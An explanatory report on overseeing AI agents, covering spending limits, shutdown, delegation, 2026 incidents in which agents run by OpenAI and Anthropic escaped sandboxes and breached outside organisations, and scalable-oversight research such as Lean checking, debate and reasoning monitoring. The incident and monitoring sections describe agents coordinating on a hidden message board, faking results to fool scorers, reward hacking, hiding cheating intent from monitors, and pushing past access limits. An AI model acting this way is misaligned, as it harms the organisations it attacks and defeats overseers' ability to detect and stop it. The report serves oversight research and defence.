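Before the agent starts, someone decides which data it can open, which tools it can use, how much it can spend and how many actions it can take. Software outside the agent then enforces those limits. If the agent tries to exceed them, the software blocks the action or sends it to a person for approval.

A well-enforced limit works however fast the agent acts, even when nobody is watching. If the retailer caps refunds at $500 a day, the stuck agent loses $500 instead of $4,000. The cap has to apply to the daily total, since a limit of $50 per refund would still allow 2,000 refunds in a day, worth $100,000. The retailer also needs a limit for all its agents together, because 1,000 agents with a cap of $500 each could lose $500,000 a day.

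The Singapore Consensus applies an older principle from computer security called least privilege, under which an agent has only the access its current task requires. For example, an agent that needs to delete duplicate records on Monday should no longer be able to delete anything on Friday, when it is only answering emails.

Simple limits have the advantage of not needing AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report on safety that covers placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. A spending cap is a similar safeguard because it works by subtraction and doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

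Tight limits can be inconvenient. Anthropic describes isolating an agent from other systems as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability. When a limit blocks legitimate work, staff will want to widen it, and they may not narrow it afterwards. Limits also don't prevent harm from actions they allow. An agent with permission to answer customers can give all of them the wrong return date. And a limit fails if the agent finds a route that nobody thought to block, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

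For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and aviation. They propose that an agent's authority should match how well an organisation can contain it, trace its actions and oversee it. More authority than that creates danger, while less creates needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, but it fits the retailer's case. Raising the refund cap from $500 to $50,000 would make sense only if the retailer also improved its monitoring or required approval for large refunds.

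### Shutdown

To shut an agent down, someone has to decide that it should stop, cut off its access, halt the programs that run it and check that it has stopped. The retailer has to arrange for this in advance.

Someone on every shift must have the authority to stop the agent, and must know that the company won't punish her for a false alarm. If she expects to be blamed for the sales the retailer loses when she stops the agent for an hour, she will wait until she is certain something is wrong.

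People need to be able to stop an agent through a system it doesn't control. A confused agent may misread an instruction to stop, and one with the wrong goals may have a reason to ignore it. Suspending the agent's login blocks its access to the database even if it doesn't comply, as long as it can't restore the login. For this reason, Singapore's authorities recommend running such safeguards on a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

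The agent needs a safe state to stop in. Suppose it is moving 1,000 customer records from an old table to a new one, and the supervisor stops it after 600. Neither table is complete, and programs that read either one will produce errors. The retailer can avoid this by having the database treat the whole move as a unit that either finishes or leaves everything as it was. In other cases it may be better to slow the agent down or pause it before stopping it completely, and the Singapore Consensus recommends having all of these options.

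Finally, someone has to know about every running copy. An agent may have started helper agents or scheduled a task for midnight, and these can continue after the main program stops. The retailer needs a register of what is running, who started it and which logins it uses. Logins that expire after an hour are a useful backup because a forgotten copy then loses access, unless it can renew its own login.

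If each of these four things were independently in place 95 per cent of the time, all four would be in place together only about 81 per cent of the time. The retailer can find out which ones are missing by practising a shutdown on an ordinary day.

Stopping 1,000 agents for an hour leaves about 250,000 actions undone, so companies that depend heavily on agents will hesitate to shut them down. Shutdown also doesn't reverse what the agents have already done, and the retailer still has to recover the refunds and restore the records. The Singapore Consensus calls for operators to be able to reverse an agent's effects as well as stop it, but it describes its controls as measures for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It doesn't address an agent that works exactly as built and is effective at pursuing the wrong goals, which is the case that worries people who accept the last-invention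 argument.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the retailer's main agent passes refunds to a helper agent, which deals with a payment company's agent. The helper gets its instructions from the main agent, so it can't easily tell whether a person wanted the refund or the main agent initiated it.

Anthropic therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it to a helper agent, while it is still possible to compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks again when the helper returns its results, because the helper may have read hidden instructions while working. The first check can block the task, but the second only attaches a warning to the results, so the main agent could still act on them.

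When agents delegate, people also need to know who is responsible for overseeing them. The Singapore Consensus gives this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents. The operator should maintain coherent oversight along the whole chain and keep logs consistent across agents. The retailer has this job if it runs the software itself, but if it rents a service that assigns the work, the job falls mainly to the service's operator.

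This is a sensible rule, because the operator can see the whole chain of agents, while each agent sees only part of it. But it is a recommendation about who should do the work and doesn't settle who pays for the harm. It is also harder to apply across companies. The retailer and the payment company each run their own agents, so each might assume that the other is checking for duplicate refunds. Their contract should specify who checks for them and who can stop a payment.

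The Singapore Consensus also recommends giving every agent its own identity, along with proof of whom it acts for and what it may do. If the helper uses the main agent's login, no one could tell from the log which of them issued a refund, and suspending that login would stop both. A helper's permissions should also be no wider than those of the agent that started it.

The number of agents can grow quickly. If one agent starts five helpers and each of those starts five more, the retailer has 31 agents. If each had its own $500 daily refund cap, together they could lose $15,500 a day. The retailer should therefore make them share one cap and limit how many helpers they can start. The Singapore Consensus treats overseeing many interacting agents as an unsolved problem.

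### Combining the forms

The Singapore Consensus recommends combining approval at checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. The retailer could set limits on all actions, require approval for the 40 permanent ones, and review a sample of the rest the next morning. Approvals would take two hours a day and the sample an hour and 40 minutes. That is far less than 17 hours, but overseeing 1,000 agents at the same rate would still take about 460 people.

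The best way to reduce this work is to make more actions reversible. The retailer could hold outgoing emails for an hour and keep deleted tables for 30 days. If this left each agent with only ten permanent actions a day, approving them would take half an hour per agent, and 1,000 agents would need about 63 approvers instead of 250. Someone would still have to check the emails within the hour for the delay to be useful.

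Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than requiring human approval of every action. It has a commercial reason to want this, but the testers' results and the effort of reviewing 2,000 actions support its position for routine work. They don't support removing the approval requirement for actions that nobody can undo, because a supervisor can't intervene effectively after such an action.

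| Form of oversight | Speed it suits | Can people undo the harm? | Stakes it suits | Use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A few actions a day | Often not | High | A new agent's first payments to suppliers |
| Checkpoint approval | Fast work with few risky actions | Not for the actions that wait | Medium to high | Permanent deletions and large refunds |
| Live monitoring | Slow enough for a person to react | Mostly | Low to medium | Replies to an unusual backlog of complaints |
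| Batch review | Any speed | Yes, until the review | Low for each action | Corrections to customer records |
| Limits set in advance | Any speed, including faster than people | Sometimes | Any, and essential when high | A $500 daily cap on refunds |
| Shutdown | Any speed, but harm continues until the agent stops | Only if backups or other remedies exist | High or unknown | An agent whose behaviour nobody can explain |

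## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Both companies know far more about supervising agents than a retailer would, so these incidents are a useful check on how oversight works outside an experiment. In the worst case, the victim's employees were the ones who cut the agents off.

### The attack on Hugging Face

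The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It relied instead on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. A security tool monitored the network, and staff were on call to answer its alerts. OpenAI also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

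People had several chances to intervene before the attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a later security incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

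The June alert is the most worrying of these episodes because the right people saw it and had the authority to act, but they let the run continue. They may have done so because staff who run hacking tests expect to see hacking.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and a few refused.

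Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of their runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents inside the company's network. Staff investigated, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. That was on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

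OpenAI then stopped the tests and began shutting down the family of research models behind most of the attack. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with these models had stopped, but they later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, whenever they use tools in training or tests (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

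OpenAI says that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company reached this conclusion after improving its monitors with hindsight. Paging the team earlier would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, and in June the staff who received an alert chose not to stop it.

### What outsiders could check

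The account of who noticed what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR agreed with OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, but the agreement excluded the safeguards, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR found that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction.

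The two reports differ on whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found faked results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The reports may describe different runs or logs, so a reviewer who relies on transcripts needs to know which account applies to hers. METR found only small trials, aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people, but it could not rule out larger falsifications that it had missed.

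In late July, before it began this review, METR called for investigations that would also trace such behaviour to its causes in training and test whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Three other incidents

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files, but that there was no sign of patient records. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Any supervision the agent had failed to alert the company for at least six weeks, and the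 company then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the public heard about it. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber tests and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

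OpenAI's new monitoring was in use by 20 September, when a research model in training reached the internet without permission. The model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and it consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic stop had failed, which confused the staff. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failure. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers, either of which would have prevented the access.

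### The delays compared

| Incident | Unauthorised access | Company knew its agents were responsible | Time until it knew | Others learned of the company's role | Time until they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 20 July (victim), 21 July (public) | 9 to 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | 10 September (government) | 84 days |
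| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | Up to 120 days | 30 July (public) | 91 to 120 days for the earliest event |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September | About 18 minutes | 25 September (public) | 5 days |

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face is generous to OpenAI. Its agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials without permission on 26 May, in unrelated work. Counting from that date, OpenAI took 55 days to recognise that its agents were misusing the platform.

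OpenAI noticed the September incident far sooner than the July attack, which is good evidence that monitoring can speed up detection. But this is only one case, and the monitor was looking for behaviour the company had just learned to expect. Stopping the run took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows for deciding whether an alarm is false. An organisation that measures only detection speed would count September as a success despite this delay.

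### Poor supervision or badly designed tests?

One reading of these incidents is that people were absent or slow when needed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling large parts of it. But the June alert came two weeks before the attack, so OpenAI had time to prevent it. Its staff were slow to recognise the danger and decide to stop, and those delays are easier to reduce than human reaction times. Even September's delay of two and a half hours would have been short enough in July if someone had been warned a day ahead and had begun to stop the run.

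The other reading is that misconfigured tests caused the incidents and ordinary security would have prevented them. Anthropic's breaches came from misconfigured tests, and a configuration error let OpenAI's model reach the internet in September. In July, OpenAI had disabled safeguards and given its agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

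The case for better tests is strong, but ordinary security did fail once in July. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI removed the credentials agents had misused, blocked the weak points it knew about and rebuilt the affected service. Less than two days after the rebuilt service started, agents reached the internet again. They used previously unknown flaws, so the usual software updates would not have stopped them, but cutting off the network more completely might have.

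Neither reading explains why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI found that the agents' cheating and attempts to probe the computers around them had increased during training, sometimes because the training rewarded this behavior. In another case, OpenAI told an internal model to post its results for the NanoGPT speedrun only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The contest's instructions were to post results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model did so. The company could have prevented this by withholding access to GitHub, but this model often kept trying when it met such a limit, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user.

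Adding a person does not always prevent harm. In March, a Meta employee followed flawed advice from an AI agent and exposed sensitive data to engineers who were not authorized to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours, although Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. The agent could not have caused the exposure unless the employee acted on its advice, so the incident happened with a human in the loop.

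Misconfiguration better explains how the agents got out, but it does not explain why a run continued after the June alert or why stopping one took so long in September. Companies will make more configuration errors, so they need people who can recognise the results and are willing to interrupt a test that may turn out to be harmless.

### Which pauses have ended?

OpenAI's two main pauses in training have both ended. The first lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company announced this pause on 18 August and said it had wanted time to strengthen its safeguards. The second pause affected its largest planned training run, which was still on hold when the company published its report on the attack on 26 August.

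The second pause followed the escape of 20 September and covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. It ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before resuming, the company had teams of agents attack its strengthened research environments. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used.

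OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited, because routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect could still exist. But the test was more severe because researchers had given the attacking agents code and hints.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by 22 October.

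### How much is missing from the record?

These incidents do not show how often agents misbehave. The 700 agents that attacked in the July tests were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, but more than half of those that used the message board. Neither share would be a good estimate of how likely the retailer's database agent is to misbehave, because that agent has ordinary safeguards and tasks it can complete.

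The delays in the table are also probably shorter than those across all incidents, because the table includes only incidents that someone has found. An agent that broke into a computer in June and still hasn't been noticed would have a longer delay than any of them. But companies may also have stopped many agents within minutes without announcing it, and leaving out those cases would make delays look longer than they usually are.

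The number of known cases cannot show which developer supervises its agents best, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will appear worse than one that does neither.

The July attack also provides little evidence about whether people could correct a much more capable system. Hugging Face could end it by cutting off access because the agents still depended on computers that people controlled. METR did not investigate whether the same agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

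More cases are likely to emerge. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Some of these cases involved models that used the internet in unintended ways or lacked suitable restrictions. The company is still reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expects this to take months.

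## Can people check work they could not do themselves?

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Suppose the retailer's accounts are out by $8,412.50, and an AI agent reports that someone forgot to record three of the month's 2,000 invoices. There are about 1.3 billion ways to pick three invoices from 2,000, but a bookkeeper can add up the agent's three in a few seconds. She also has to check that those three are missing from the ledger, because hundreds of other sets of three might add up to the same amount.

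When checking is this easy, people can oversee a system that is far better at the work than they are. The clearest recent examples come from mathematics.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as a chain of steps. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People can also export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026).

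Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone mistakenly assumes a number that is both above 10 and below 5, Lean will accept a proof of anything about it, because no such number exists. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and experts can disagree about whether they match the intended question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passes Lean's checks, but that mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question.

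A month later, OpenAI released many more results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It is unclear who caught the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

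*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People have to check the other 58 per cent by reading the arguments. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

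Reading the manuscripts will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Announcing verified work first would be a good rule for any organisation whose AI produces more than its experts can read.

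### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find this proof.

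Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional write-up. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The Lean community checked the proof in one day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how.

The checkers needed to know that the code proved the right statement. A formal version of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that included it, well before anyone had a proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and several proof-checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof. These programs worked on an inert copy of the proof,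 so hidden malicious code could not have interfered with them.

People therefore had to check only one short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines. Mathematicians did not have to take Anthropic's word for anything, though they might have been suspicious of an announcement made the day after the company's stock market debut.

The Lean and Mathlib communities say they have full confidence in the proof. But IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December no journal had published a complete human-readable account. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, and its president noted that they predate AI.

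Nobody fully understands the proof yet. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was publishing before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So people can be almost certain that an AI's result is true without knowing why. That may be enough for a theorem, but it would not be enough for a plan to reorganise a power grid, because the people in charge need to know which assumptions the plan rests on and what to do if one fails.

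### Work without a proof

Suppose an AI advises the retailer to close 40 shops over ten years and build warehouses instead. An accountant can check the arithmetic, but nobody will know for years whether the advice was good. Even then, the retailer won't see what would have happened if it had kept the shops. Its owners and employees may also disagree about what a good result would be. Lean could confirm that the plan follows from its assumptions, but not that shoppers will behave as the plan assumes.

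Choosing a research direction is similar. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

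Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and companies have since released stronger models. The study is more useful for what it suggests about checking. The judges had already researched the same questions, so they were well placed to notice if an agent had missed the point. A manager without that background might have accepted the work because the code ran and the report was tidy. If AI took on questions that no person had worked on, nobody would have the judges' advantage.

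### Critique and debate

Researchers have tried to extend people's judgement by having AI systems help check other AI systems. In the simplest method, called critique, one model produces an answer, another lists possible faults, and a person checks each one. The person may be able to confirm that line 212 of a program divides by zero even if they would never have found the error themselves.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. When the code contained naturally occurring AI errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of human experts in 63 per cent of cases. The model also reported faults that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught a similar number of real faults.

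An AI critic is less useful if it gives a verdict without identifying a fault that someone can check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The model called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). The two AI systems disagreed, and experts still had to do the audit.

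Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to deal with this in *AI safety via debate*. Two models defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements and respond to each other. A human judge picks the winner, which is rewarded in training. The hope is that, in a fair contest, a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

At the retailer, one model might claim that no program uses the old sales table. The other might reply that the tax program reads it every January, and cite the line of code that does so. The judge can then settle the debate by looking at that line, without searching the company's software.

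Mathematics gives a reason to hope that debate could help a judge check harder claims. Suppose someone claims that a player can force a win in a game that lasts ten more moves, with 30 choices at each move. The game could go about 590 trillion ways. In a debate, one side plays the winning strategy and the other picks the replies most likely to defeat it, so the judge needs to follow only one game. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in a class called NP. If both sides debate perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which most experts believe is much larger.

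Real debaters don't play perfectly. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes found a way to exploit this, which she described in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge which step fails.

Most experiments have used reading tests, in which the debaters can see a long story and the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), the debaters and judges were all people. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), used AI debaters. Human judges reached 88 per cent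 accuracy after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

These tests give the debaters more information than the judge, but not necessarily more ability. That difference mattered when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had a weaker model judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate always did better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge could not see. On mathematics, logic and similar tasks, the results were mixed. A judge of superhuman work would need help with this kind of difficulty, where she has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

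### Smaller parts and weaker teachers

Another method breaks a task into parts that a person can check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step by reading a page or two instead of the novel. The summaries of whole books were usually sensible, but they were as good as human ones for only about 5 per cent of books.

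The method has worked far better in formal mathematics. Volunteers have long used what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a blueprint, a map of a proof that shows each statement and the others it depends on. Someone with a few free hours could take on a single statement. In August 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s but had not finished writing in Lean. Apart from occasional comments on priorities, people contributed only the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's, and proved them in eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the total at 13 million lines of code and 30,300 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who had been leading a five-year project to do the same, compiled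 the code himself.

Nobody had to read the 30,300 theorems, because Lean confirms that they combine into a proof of the final one. A book summary has no such guarantee. Each passage may be accurate while the summary misses that the narrator was lying, which only a reader of the whole book would notice. An agent can create the same problem by copying a customer list into a folder in one step and opening that folder to outsiders in another.

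Weak-to-strong training takes a different approach. Instead of checking each answer, people hope that a strong model will learn what its weaker teacher meant, and not copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model in the place of human supervisors. They trained the small model to do a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success as

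share of the gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the small model's accuracy, S is the large model's accuracy after learning from it, and C is what the large model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If W is 60 per cent, C is 90 and S is 75, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 did much better than its teacher, a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks it came close to GPT-3.5 when the researchers added a term to the training that favored its own confident answers. This is encouraging, since GPT-2 was far weaker than GPT-4. But training on the teacher's labels alone worked poorly for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the task closest to real supervision. The researchers could also measure how much of GPT-4's ability the training had recovered only because they had the correct answers. Someone supervising a superhuman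 system would not have those answers, so she couldn't tell how far the system still fell short of what it could do.

### What happens as the gap widens?

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much harder oversight becomes as the overseen system gets stronger. It treats oversight as a game between the two and uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. In its basic form, the formula is

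P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is how many rating points stronger the other side is at that game. An equal opponent gives the overseer a 50 per cent chance. If the opponent is 200 points stronger, her chance is 24 per cent, and at 400 points it is 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues assumed that as a model's general ability increases, its rating at a particular game stays flat until it is competent enough to play, then rises, then levels off. They fitted this pattern to four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a war game, and finding a backdoor (a deliberately hidden weakness) in computer code.

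They then considered a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Whether this helps depends on how much easier it is to oversee than to deceive. Suppose the overseer's role gives it a 600-point advantage, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Overseeing the final system directly works 76 per cent of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps works 91 per cent of the time, and both work 83 per cent of the time. With three models in between, the chance that every step works falls to 80 per cent, because more steps can fail. If the overseer's role gives no advantage, adding one model in between lowers the chance of success from 9 to 6 per cent.

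In the four games, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success for a chain when the final system was 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for stronger systems. These percentages are not forecasts for real AI, because the overseen side in each game was trying to win, and a real system might not be trying to deceive anyone. Better-designed games could also give the overseer more of an advantage. Still, the range from 9.4 to 51.7 per cent suggests that the choice of method matters a lot, and no method in the study was reliable enough for cases where even one failure would be unacceptable.

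### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person, or another model, can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This can help an overseer who is less capable than the model, because the reasoning may reveal an intention that is not obvious from the finished work.

OpenAI researchers showed how useful reading a model's reasoning could be in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough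 of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Developers who want to read honest reasoning therefore have to avoid penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. Most of the hints were simple. Monitors might do better at catching complicated misconduct, because a model may need to write more down when a task takes many steps.

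In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this form of monitoring had become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. That is a bad sign for oversight, because a method that works on weaker models is of little use if it fails on the models that most need monitoring. The method still has some value. That same month, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but a model's actions still need watching when its reasoning looks innocent.

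### Who checks the checker?

If people use one AI system to check another, they need a reason to trust the checker. A third system could check the checker, but then someone would have to check the third system. Good's proviso already had this problem, because people would be relying on the machine itself to explain how to control it.

In mathematics, a chain of checks can end at a program simple enough for people to examine. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those proofs assume set theory, so the chain ends in assumptions that mathematicians already rely on.

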